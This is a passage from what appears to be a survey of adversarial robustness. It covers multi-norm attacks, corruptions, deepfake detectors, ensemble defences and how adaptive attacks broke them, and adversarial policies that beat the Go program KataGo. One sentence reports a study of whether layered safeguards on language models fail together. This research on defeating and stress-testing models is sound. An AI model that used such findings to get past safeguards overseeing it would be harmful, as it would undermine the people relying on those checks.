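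They also measure how quickly accuracy falls when an attack differs slightly from those used in training, for example when the L2 budget rises from 0.50 to 0.51. A defence that fails just outside its training budget would be of little use, because real attackers don't know or respect the limit. They find that trends from single-norm research, such as those on network size and extra data, don't necessarily hold when a network faces several types of attack. The steady rise of the CIFAR-10 record is therefore weak evidence of progress on other perturbations.

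Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, still ranks worst-case robustness to multiple attacks first among five open problems, and reports a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness in leading CIFAR-10 networks. The ranking draws on only nine sources, including MultiRobustBench, so it adds little independent evidence.

### Composite changes of colour and angle

Some natural changes to an image have only a few parameters. Shifts of hue, saturation, brightness or contrast each have one for the whole image, as does rotation. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) search for the worst combination of such changes by running projected gradient descent on each one. They also search for the most harmful of the 120 orders in which five changes can be applied.

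On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, networks trained on these composite attacks were robust to each change alone and in combination, and clearly more so than networks trained only on L-infinity attacks. However, the tests used the same kinds of change as the training, so they don't show protection against new kinds. Dai and colleagues also point out that global shifts of colour and angle are weaker attacks than those that optimise colour or position pixel by pixel.

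### Ordinary corruptions

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training also helps with noise, blur and weather. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), Evgenia Rusak and colleagues found that L-infinity adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially on foggy and low-contrast images, and that it also lowered accuracy on corrupted MNIST digits. They note that this conflicts with the gains Ford and colleagues had seen on CIFAR-10-C.

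In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021), Klim Kireev and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the choice of perturbation budget. They show that adversarial training with a well-chosen budget improves accuracy on corrupted images from CIFAR-10 and 100 ImageNet classes, and that the gains add to those from AugMix, DeepAugment and similar methods. It also does better than training with Gaussian noise. A network trained with noise of a single fixed standard deviation can overfit to that noise level and lose accuracy on other corruptions.

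Maini and colleagues' results may explain why the budget matters so much. On CIFAR-10-C, their L2 network scored 82.7% and their multi steepest descent network 74.2%, although the second is far more robust to the union of attacks. Each network keeps about 92% of its clean accuracy, so the L2 network does better on corrupted images because it does better on clean ones. If a large budget lowers clean accuracy by 10 points, the resulting loss on corrupted images can easily exceed the gain from added stability.

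The comparison with ordinary training is less clear because it depends on which undefended network is the baseline. Maini and colleagues' undefended network scored 66.0% on CIFAR-10-C, so even their L-infinity network, at 75.0%, looks like a large improvement. Yin and colleagues' undefended network scored 77.3%. Against that baseline, L-infinity training would have lowered accuracy, though L2 training would still have raised it.

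Adversarially trained networks can do well on average across perturbations and still lose accuracy in fog and at low contrast. Yin and colleagues also found these losses and attributed them to a greater reliance on low frequencies.

### Spurious correlations

In other cases the test images are unperturbed, but a cue that predicted the label in training no longer does. In the Waterbirds dataset, water birds mostly appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. A network that relies on the background does well on these typical images but misclassifies a duck in a forest. Earlier work found that adversarial training can increase reliance on such cues.

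Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, show that adversarial training can also reduce reliance on spurious features. Each example in their model has a core feature, which always indicates the true class, and a spurious feature, which agrees with the class in a share $\zeta$ of the training examples. They first fit a linear classifier to clean data, then perturb the data to attack that classifier and fit a second classifier to the perturbed data.

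A simplified calculation shows how the outcome can go either way. Let the core feature point towards the true class with an average strength of $\mu_1$, and let the background point towards its own usual class with strength $\mu_2$. Averaged over all examples, the background's signal about the true class is $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2$. An L-infinity attack pushes both features by $\varepsilon$ towards the wrong class, which leaves

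$$\mu_1-\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad(2\zeta-1)\mu_2-\varepsilon .$$

Subtracting the same amount from both signals shrinks the weaker one by a larger proportion. With $\mu_1=\mu_2=1$, $\zeta=0.75$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, the ratio of the background signal to the core signal falls from a half to a third, so the second classifier gains less from using the background. If the background is easier to recognise ($\mu_2=2$) and the correlation is stronger ($\zeta=0.95$), the ratio rises from 1.8 to about 2.1.

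The full analysis gives the same pattern. L-infinity perturbations reduce reliance on the background when the training data are moderately biased, and even when the data are extremely biased if the core feature is easy to learn. The experiments, including one with standard adversarial training, used synthetic data built to match the theory. It is not yet known how well the conditions describe photographs, where nobody can directly measure the strength of each feature.

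### Deepfake detectors

A change of dataset can erase the gain from adversarial training even when the attack stays the same. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) trained five detectors of manipulated faces on the video dataset FaceForensics++ and tested them on both that dataset and another, Celeb-DF-V2. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 9/255 and used projected gradient descent, a single gradient step, or FPBA, an attack that also targets the image's frequencies.

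The table gives the average share of attacked images that the detectors misclassified. "Other design" means that the attacker computed the perturbation on a different type of detector.

| Adversarial training | Same dataset, same design | Same dataset, other design | New dataset, same design | New dataset, other design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
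| The same, with attacks from several designs | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| Single gradient step | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| FPBA, with attacks from several designs | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |

Every method in the table cut the error rate by at least 30 percentage points on the original dataset. On the new dataset, the best method cut it by 7 points, and training with single gradient steps raised it by at least 10. Training on attacks from several designs helped a lot against unfamiliar attackers, but only on the original dataset.

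Serrano and colleagues computed all the test attacks on detectors without adversarial training. An attacker with access to the defended detector could create stronger attacks, so the low error rates on the original dataset are probably too optimistic. The error rates on the new dataset also include faces that the detectors would have misjudged without any attack. After adversarial training, the detectors were slightly better at telling real faces from fake ones in clean images from the new dataset, but their resistance to attack did not carry over to that dataset.

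## Ensembles on shifted data and under attack

Developers can build an ensemble without a new training method, by training the same kind of network several times or combining networks that already exist. An ensemble helps more when its members make different mistakes.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three networks sort pictures into cats and dogs. Each is wrong on 10% of the pictures, independently of the others, and the majority decides. The vote is wrong if exactly two networks are wrong or if all three are, which has a probability of

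$$3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3=0.028.$$

If three independent networks are each wrong on 10% of the pictures, their majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%. With five such networks, the error falls to 0.9%. But voting increases the error when each network is wrong more than half the time, which can happen under severe corruptions and attacks. If three independent networks are each wrong on 60% of the pictures, their vote is wrong on 65%.

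Independence matters just as much. Suppose that, out of 100 pictures, networks A and B are both wrong on five, B and C on another five, and A and C on five more. Each network is still wrong on only ten pictures, but the vote is wrong on fifteen.

If two networks have the same error rate $p$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of inputs on which both are wrong is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

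If each member of an ensemble has an error rate of 10%, two members are both wrong on 1% of inputs when their errors are independent, and on 6.4% when their errors have a correlation of 0.6. A majority vote among three members is wrong whenever any two of them are, so at this correlation its error can't be below 6.4%.

A similar limit applies to averages. Let each of $M$ members have an output with variance $\sigma^2$ across training runs, and let every pair have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the sum contains $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$ each, so the variance of the average is

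$$\frac{M\sigma^2+M(M-1)\,r\sigma^2}{M^2}=\sigma^2\Big(r+\frac{1-r}{M}\Big).$$

Only the second term shrinks as the ensemble grows. With $r=0.6$, five members remove 32% of the variance, and no number of members removes more than 40%. Averaging also doesn't correct a mistake that every member makes in the same way, because that mistake doesn't vary between training runs.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately by different people fail independently. They had 27 programs written to the same specification and ran each on a million inputs. Each program was very reliable, but several of them failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Networks in an ensemble usually have even more in common than those programs, since they learn from the same data and often have the same design.

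### Deep ensembles

In 2017, Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell proposed the deep ensemble, which is now the standard method. Its members are networks with the same design and training data that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. These differences are enough to make training end at different solutions. The ensemble averages the members' probabilities.

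Their main aim was to get better estimates of confidence. A network is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the images to which it assigns a confidence of 80%. Single networks are often overconfident, especially on unfamiliar inputs. If one member of an ensemble is 95% sure that a picture shows a cat and another is 95% sure that it shows a dog, averaging their predictions appropriately gives each animal about 50%.

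In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared deep ensembles with several other ways to estimate uncertainty, using test data that included corrupted images. As the corruptions became more severe, accuracy and calibration got worse for every method. Deep ensembles performed best overall, and about five members gave most of the benefit. The variance formula helps explain why so few were enough, since five members achieve 80% of the largest possible reduction in variance, whatever the correlation between members.

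These comparisons left open whether the benefit came from combining different networks or from having a better classifier. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 137 CIFAR-10 networks, 78 ImageNet networks and ensembles of four, using Taori and colleagues' measure of effective robustness. If differences between members gave protection beyond that of a better classifier, the ensembles would lie above the trend line for single networks.

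The ensembles followed almost the same trend line as single networks, with coefficients that differed by at most 1% when the two groups were fitted separately. Results were similar for scores that reward well-judged probabilities, for calibration, and on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. Combining networks of different designs but similar accuracy didn't help either.

### Disagreement between members

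The benefit of averaging can be computed exactly for the Brier score, which is the squared distance between a network's probabilities and the correct answer. If $B$ is this score and $\bar f$ the average of the members, then

$$\text{average of the members' } B\;-\;B(\bar f)=\text{variance of the members' probabilities}.$$

Suppose an ensemble's two members assign a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 for the class "cat". Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The ensemble averages their probabilities to get 0.7 and scores 0.18. The difference of 0.08 is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the two classes. Disagreement therefore measures how much the ensemble improves on its members' average score.

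Abe and colleagues found that a larger network improves on mostly the same images as an ensemble does. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network that had nearly the same average Brier score. The ensemble's and the wider network's improvements over one ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 across the CIFAR-10 test images and 0.76 across a newly collected test set. Two ensembles of equal quality, or two single networks, would have shown about as much similarity.

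They also checked whether disagreement between ensemble members can help detect unfamiliar inputs. Members disagree more on shifted data, but each member is also less certain there. When the researchers compared original and shifted images on which the members were equally uncertain, the disagreement was almost the same. Measuring disagreement therefore added little to what the members' own uncertainty could already detect.

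These results remove one reason to choose an ensemble, the belief that it loses less accuracy under shift than an equally accurate single network. An ensemble is still more accurate than its members on both original and shifted data, and Abe and colleagues recommend it as a reliable way to improve a network. Training one network to match an ensemble isn't always easy, whereas a developer can train the members of an ensemble in parallel with settings that already work. The developer may also have no larger network to switch to.

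### Members that use different cues

Networks with different designs still receive the same pixels, so noise or fog alters their input in the same way. In *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021) gave each ensemble member a different version of the image, such as a greyscale, blurred or sharpened copy or a drawing of the edges. Simple image filters produce all of these versions, so the method needs no extra labels.

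On ImageNet, they compared one ResNet-50 with two ensembles of eight, all trained only on clean photographs. Corruption errors are relative to AlexNet's.

| Classifier | Clean error | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 24.4% | 76.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 21.5% | 70.4 |
| Ensemble with different cues | 21.6% | 67.9 |

The two ensembles are equally accurate on clean images, so a general gain in accuracy can't explain the extra 2.6-point improvement. This is a small exception to the pattern Abe and colleagues found, although the comparison covers only synthetic corruptions.

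Yin and colleagues' experiments suggest why different cues help. Their network that received images with the high frequencies filtered out did better on glass blur but worse in fog. An ensemble can include such a network without depending on it. Yeo and colleagues' filters may, however, suit the corruptions in ImageNet-C particularly well. They found the blurred copy most useful under noise and the sharpened copy most useful under changes of contrast. They report that the exact choice of filters mattered little, but they didn't test classifiers on corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C.

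A simple average gives a badly disturbed member as much influence as any other. For tasks that require a number for every pixel, such as estimating distance, Yeo and colleagues therefore have each network also predict its own uncertainty $\sigma_j$. They combine the predictions $z_j$ as

$$\hat z=\frac{\sum_j z_j/\sigma_j^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}.$$

Suppose one network estimates a distance of 2 metres with an uncertainty of 0.1, and another estimates 3 metres with an uncertainty of 0.5. The combined estimate is 2.04 metres, close to the one with lower uncertainty. This works only if a network's uncertainty is higher when its estimate is likely to be wrong. Ordinary networks often kept reporting low uncertainty when distortion ruined their predictions, so the researchers trained the uncertainty estimates on strongly distorted images and left those types of distortion out of the test.

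On these tasks, the ensemble with different cues kept improving as it grew, while the deep ensemble levelled off much sooner. The variance formula predicts this difference if different cues make the members' errors less correlated.

### Attacks on an average

Independent errors help against random disturbances, but an attacker can look for one change that harms the whole ensemble. If two versions of the cat-and-dog classifier, each with 3,072 weights of plus or minus 1, have the same weights on 80% of the inputs, the other 20% cancel when the ensemble averages the two scores. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can then move the average by $2{,}458\,\varepsilon$ instead of $3{,}072\,\varepsilon$. Overturning a score of 10 therefore takes a change of 0.0041 per input instead of 0.0033. If the weights agreed on half the inputs, as they would by chance, the required change would still only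 double.

Tests on deep networks confirm that plain ensembles offer little protection. Yeo and colleagues attacked networks that estimate the orientation of surfaces in a room, using changes of up to 8/255. The error was 13.0 for a single network, 13.4 for a deep ensemble, 10.4 for the ensemble with different cues and 5.5 for an adversarially trained network. The attack took only ten steps, and a stronger one might well reduce the advantage of using different cues.

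The number of attack steps can determine whether an ensemble appears more robust than a single network. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, attacked ordinary wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, also at 8/255. After 20 steps, a single network had an accuracy of 9% and an ensemble of two had 38%. After 500 steps, the single network was at 4% and the ensemble at 2%.

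### Weak defences in combination

Feature squeezing, proposed by Weilin Xu and colleagues, combines weak defences in the hope that they make up for each other's weaknesses. It runs a classifier on the original picture, on a copy with fewer colours, and on a smoothed copy. Reducing the colours removes tiny changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few. If the three answers differ too much, the system rejects the picture as an attack. Xu and colleagues reported a detection accuracy of 99.7% against attacks that did not take the defence into account.

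He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested a defence that combines two filters, colour reduction and smoothing, against an attacker who knew about it. They defeated each filter on every image they tried, about 100 from each dataset. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 size of the change needed to fool the network was 0.21 without a defence, 0.21 with smoothing and 0.95 with colour reduction. Smoothing therefore added no protection, and the full system was not much stronger than colour reduction alone.

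He et al. also combined three attack detectors that different groups had designed separately. Getting past all three took hardly more distortion than getting past the best one. They found that the same altered picture often defeats several defences at once, as one would expect when the defences' errors are correlated. The low distortion matters because any defence will fail if the attacker can change the picture without limit.

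### Training for diversity

If shared weaknesses are the problem, developers can try to train them away. Diversity training adds a term that rewards differences between the $K$ members:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}L\big(f_k(x),y\big)-\gamma\,D\big(f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)\big).$$

Here $D$ measures how much the members differ and $\gamma$ sets its weight. The members should still agree on the correct class, so $D$ has to reward some other kind of difference. Tianyu Pang and colleagues' ADP, from 2019, rewards members for assigning different probabilities to the wrong classes. Sanjay Kariyappa and Moinuddin Qureshi's GAL rewards them for gradients that point in different directions, so that a step that harms one member harms the others less.

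In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry re-examined thirteen published defences, including ADP and an ensemble of networks that compute with different numerical precision. Their adaptive attacks got past all thirteen, although most of the defences' developers had tried to test against such attacks. ADP's failure shows that an ensemble's members can differ by the measure used in training and still fail on the same perturbation.

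Later tests of diversity methods give higher figures, but these are less impressive when compared with those of a single robust network. Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, compared six ensemble defences on CIFAR-10, each with eight small ResNet-20 networks, under attacks with the usual budget of 8/255. The last column shows the results when the ensemble uses the highest probability any member gives each class instead of the average.

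| Defence | Clean | Projected gradient descent, average | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRS | 83.2% | 12.3% | 9.1% | 7.7% |
| SoE | 82.2% | 38.5% | 32.7% | 18.4% |
| ADP | 82.1% | 39.6% | 35.5% | 27.7% |
| GAL | 80.9% | 41.7% | 36.8% | 9.3% |
| CLDL | 84.2% | 45.3% | 37.0% | 15.3% |
| DVERGE | 85.1% | 41.4% | 39.2% | 35.2% |
| ADP with iGAT | 85.0% | 46.3% | 40.4% | 29.8% |

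Most of these ensembles probably owe much of their robustness to adversarial training, which developers can combine with a diversity term. Deng and Mu's addition, iGAT, attacks the whole ensemble during training and gives each image this produces mainly to the member that already handles it best. Giving the images to the weakest members instead lowered accuracy under projected gradient descent from 46% to 41%, so letting members specialise seems to work better than training each one on the images it handles worst.

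*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) reports a robust accuracy of 42.0% for a single adversarially trained ResNet-20. The study used a different attack, and AutoAttack might have lowered the figure by a few points. Even so, none of the eight-member ensembles is clearly more robust than one network of the same type. The ensembles do have higher clean accuracy, at 81 to 85% compared with 73% for the single network.

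An ensemble's robustness also depends on how its members' predictions are combined. If the ensemble picks the class given the highest probability by any member, one confident but mistaken member can determine the answer. With this rule, GAL scored 32.0% under projected gradient descent and 9.3% under AutoAttack, a gap large enough to suggest gradient masking.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

In August 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, a co-inventor of deep ensembles, proposed an ensemble within a single network. The network receives noisy copies of the picture at several resolutions. Classifiers attached to different layers each make a prediction, and the method combines these predictions with a rule that limits the influence of any one. This was meant to force an attacker to deceive all the layers and resolutions at once.

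Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, with perturbations of up to 8/255 and no adversarial training. With some adversarial training, the figures rose to about 78% and 51%. The 78% on CIFAR-10 would have been well above the record of 73.7%. Attacks on the network also produced changes that looked to people like the target class, which many researchers take as a sign of real robustness.

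About three months later, in November, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr refuted the claim by showing that the random noise and the method of combining predictions caused severe gradient masking. With standard adaptive attacks, they reduced accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100. Their starting figure for CIFAR-10 was already lower than the published one. The method adds noise to its inputs but, unlike randomised smoothing, provides no certificate, so the only evidence of its robustness was its performance against the attacks its designers had tried.

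### Adversarial training with several networks

Ensembles have a better record when combined with adversarial training, although the best-known method with "ensemble" in its name, ensemble adversarial training, produces only one network. Tramèr and colleagues introduced it in 2018 because a network trained on attacks that take a single gradient step can learn to weaken the attacks computed from it, and so score well in training without becoming robust. Their method also trains the network on images perturbed using several other, already trained networks, and the network in training has no influence over those images.

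The resulting networks resisted attacks computed on other networks, and one of them won the first round of a 2017 competition for defences. Tramèr and colleagues later added to their summary that more elaborate attacks of the same type had substantially reduced the networks' accuracy. The method defended against attackers who can't see the network, and even against them its gain depended on how well their attacks transferred.

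Grefenstette and colleagues used several networks for the prediction itself. They treated two networks as one large model, attacked the average of their outputs during training, and trained both on the resulting adversarial examples. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 500-step projected gradient descent attack.

| Model | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary networks | 2% |
| One adversarially trained network | 44% |
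| One wider network, with as many parameters as two | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained together | 52% |

Combining two robust networks after training was no better than making one network wider. The additional 5 points came from training the two together. In a jointly trained ensemble of four, the members had become parts of one larger network and were poor classifiers on their own. Their clean accuracies were between 49% and 79%, while the ensemble reached 88%. Under the strongest attack, the members' accuracies were between 24% and 44%, and the ensemble's was 50%.

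Deng and Mu offer some theory for why an ensemble of two networks can be better than one network. They study pairs of very similar images from different classes. These are hard for robust networks to classify because the networks' output changes slowly as the input changes. For simple fully connected networks that do reasonably well on such pairs, they prove that an ensemble of two has a lower expected error than a single network of the same type. The theorem doesn't show that an ensemble is better than a larger network.

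Grefenstette and colleagues concluded that extra parameters are better used for another ensemble member than for a wider network. Dbouk and Shanbhag's comparison suggests otherwise. Four ResNet-18 networks trained with MRBoost, a leading ensemble method, reached a robust accuracy of 52.2%, compared with 48.7% for one adversarially trained ResNet-18. However, the ensemble needs four times as much computation per prediction, and a larger single network could match its robustness with the same amount of computation. The two results can both be correct, because Grefenstette and colleagues tried only one way to enlarge one network design.

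### Random choice among members

A randomised ensemble picks one member at random for each input and uses only that member's answer. A prediction takes no more computation than with a single network, although the system must store all the members. The defence relies on the attacker having to choose a perturbation before knowing which member will receive it.

Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out exactly when this helps with two members. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can make each member fail. Let $q$ be the share of inputs on which the attacker can make either member fail, but no single perturbation works on both. If

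$$q>|\eta_1-\eta_2| ,$$

the best strategy is to choose each member half the time, which gives an error under attack of

$$\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-q).$$

Otherwise it is best to use only the more robust member. The formula comes from how often the attacker wins on each kind of input. If one perturbation defeats both members, the attacker always wins. If each member can be defeated, but only by different perturbations, the attacker has to guess and wins half the time. The attacker also wins half the time if only one member can be defeated.

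For example, if both members fail on 50% of inputs and $q$ is 10%, random choice lowers the error to 45%. If the second member fails on 70% and $q$ is still 10%, adding that member makes the system worse. Members should therefore be about equally robust and fail on different perturbations.

The theorem also shows a mistake in an earlier defence. In 2020, Rafael Pinot and colleagues paired a robust network with one that an attacker could always defeat, and reported that the best mixture used the robust network 90% of the time and the other 10%. According to the theorem, either an even split or the more robust network alone does at least as well as any such mixture. The mixture had seemed better only because it was tested against a weak attack, and two groups separately broke the defence in 2022.

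Dbouk and Shanbhag trained randomised ensembles of four or five members on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with perturbations of up to 8/255. Their own method, BARRE, trains the members one after another, each on attacks against the ensemble built so far.

| Network type | One network | Random choice, members trained separately | Random choice, BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
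| MobileNetV1 | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |

Choosing at random among ordinary adversarially trained networks provides most of the gain. With ResNet-18, BARRE comes within a tenth of a point of the four-network MRBoost ensemble with a quarter of the computation. BARRE's developers obtained these results themselves, using an attack they had designed for randomised ensembles and had used to break the defence by Pinot and colleagues.

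The gains are far below what is theoretically possible. If an attacker can defeat each of four members on 51% of images, the error of a randomised ensemble could be as low as 13%, but the measured error was 48%. With two members, BARRE reached a robust accuracy of 50.5%. If both were as robust as the single network, the formula implies that $q$ was only about 4%, which means that one perturbation defeated both networks on nearly every image where the attacker could defeat each of them.

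Choosing a member at random is guaranteed to be no worse than using the worst member, but averaging is not. Suppose two members each fail on a different half of the inputs and are always more confident when they are wrong. Their average fails on every input, while random choice fails half the time. But random choice adds a new source of instability, because the same undisturbed picture can get different answers on different occasions. An attacker who can submit a picture repeatedly may also keep trying until the system picks a vulnerable member.

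### Weaknesses that robust networks share

Adversarial training may make the members of an ensemble more alike. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 types of ImageNet network adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions. They computed attacks on four small networks of each kind and applied them to eight larger ones. The table gives the average accuracy of the larger networks on 2,000 images, with changes of up to 16/255.

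| Networks used to compute the attack | Accuracy of adversarially trained networks | Accuracy of ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Attacks computed on robust networks were more harmful to both kinds of target, and by far the most harmful to other robust networks. This held for convolutional networks, which look for local patterns, and for transformers, which compare patches across the whole image. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features and so share weaknesses.

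The budget is four times the usual limit for ImageNet, so the effect might be smaller in a standard test. Some of the altered images may also have come to look like another object to people, as some did in Bartoldson and colleagues' study. If so, the robust networks agreed partly because the images now showed that object. Awad and colleagues didn't ask people to classify the images.

The result also suggests that some older tests were too easy. The adversarially trained models of Grefenstette and colleagues kept an accuracy of 80% or more against attacks computed on ordinary networks. Attackers who trained their own robust network would probably have lowered that accuracy much further, even without any access to the target.

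The same question of shared failure arises when a language model has several safeguards. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) could not show that the failures of any two safeguards were more or less correlated than those in two repeat runs of the same test with no safeguard.

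## Go programs trained against the strategies that beat them

An attack on an image needs a limit on how much the image may change, and some changes within that limit alter the correct answer. The board game Go has neither problem, because an attacker can only play legal moves and the rules determine who has won. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by occupying the last empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

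*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives further reasons to expect robust Go programs. The best programs play far better than people, and an opponent can choose from only a limited set of moves each turn. Because every game is a contest, playing well and resisting attack are not in basic conflict, as clean and robust accuracy may be for images. Programs also learn by playing against themselves, and an idealised form of this self-play provably leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

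### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

David Wu's KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. For each position, its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. A tree search then tries possible continuations. The number of positions it examines per move, called visits, measures how much computation the program uses. With 4,096 visits, the 2022 version was already much stronger than the best human players.

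In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo. In their method, victim-play, a new network starts with random weights, plays many games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and learns only from its own moves. During its search, it queries KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it has no access to the weights or gradients. It first plays an early version of KataGo with no search, and moves on to a stronger version each time it wins often enough.

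The first opponent exploited a quirk of the rules by getting KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass while behind on points. The opponent then passed too, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games after only 20 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one day of computing on one processor, here an Nvidia V100). Wang and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the same opponent lost all 1,000 games.

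A second opponent, trained against the patched program, exploited a much more serious weakness. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games. Training the opponent took 2,223 GPU-days, which Tseng and colleagues estimate is about 10% of what KataGo's training took.

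This opponent is a weak Go player that human amateurs beat. KataGo beats the amateurs but loses to the opponent, as in rock-paper-scissors. Self-play had made KataGo extremely strong against normal play without making it hard to exploit.

### The cyclic weakness

The second opponent builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the opponent then surrounds from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which an amateur can do almost every time, but it doesn't. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the opponent captures the ring.

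The cause may lie in how the network judges whether a group is safe. A group with two separate enclosed spaces, called eyes, normally cannot be captured. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* discusses a hypothesis that a network may count eyes by passing a running total from stone to stone. If the stones form a ring, the total can return to its starting point and count the same eye again, so the network would judge a group with one eye to be permanently safe.

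Two other superhuman programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the opponent won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer.

### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues studied three ways to remove the weakness: training on positions taken from the attack, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different network design. They tested each defended program against an old attack and against a newly trained opponent. The table gives the attackers' win rates, with the first row taken from Wang and colleagues. The visit counts are for the defended program.

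| Defended program | Old attack | New opponent, 4,096 visits | New opponent, 65,536 visits | Opponent's training compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, May 2023 | 0% (32 visits) | 47% | – | 13% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | 3% (4,096 visits) | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | about 3% (300 visits) | 59% | 42% | 26% |
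| Transformer network | 2.5% (512 visits) | – | 78% | 467% |

The last column includes the compute used to train any earlier opponent that the new one started from. 100% is a natural benchmark, because anyone using as much compute as the program's developers could train an equally good program and win half the games.

### Training on attack positions

In December 2022, Wu began to start 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. He kept the share small to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found new forms of the attack. After five months, the original opponent almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained that opponent for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won nearly half its games with a slightly different cyclic attack.

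By December 2023, KataGo had received more than three times as much of this training, and Tseng and colleagues found two new ways to beat it. One was another cyclic attack. The other, which they call the gift attack, is the only one in the study that doesn't use a ring. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. The gift attack was trained with 6% as much compute as KataGo and won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it became much less effective above about 1,000 visits.

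Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the cyclic attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% and the gift attack's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained the opponent that had beaten the May 2023 version for another 293 GPU-days, about 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo by then. It learned to make KataGo form a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of its games, and its win rate was still rising when they stopped training.

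### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had responded to attacks as people found them. In iterated adversarial training, Tseng and colleagues automated this process and trained on the attacks far more heavily. In each round, they trained KataGo until its win rate against the latest opponent stopped improving, with 18% of its games against that opponent and the rest against itself. They then froze KataGo and trained the opponent to beat it. This is the min-max scheme of adversarial training, except that the attacker searches for a whole strategy instead of a change to one input.

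The nine defence rounds took 282 GPU-days in total, while the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as many. After each round, the program won over 95% of games against the opponent it had just trained on, given a moderate amount of search, and it also beat all the earlier opponents. But the final opponent, which the program had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits.

That opponent had taken part in the whole arms race. To imitate an outsider, Tseng and colleagues also trained an opponent that started from an early, weak version of the original attacker and played only against the final program. Using 5% of the program's compute, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096 visits. Another new opponent's win rate fell similarly, from 91% to 5%. The original attack on KataGo had soon worked at high levels of search too, so the nine rounds seem to have made strong attacks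 harder to find.

The training also made KataGo somewhat weaker. At 4,096 visits, the original version won 66% of games against the defended one, although both were far stronger than any person.

### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

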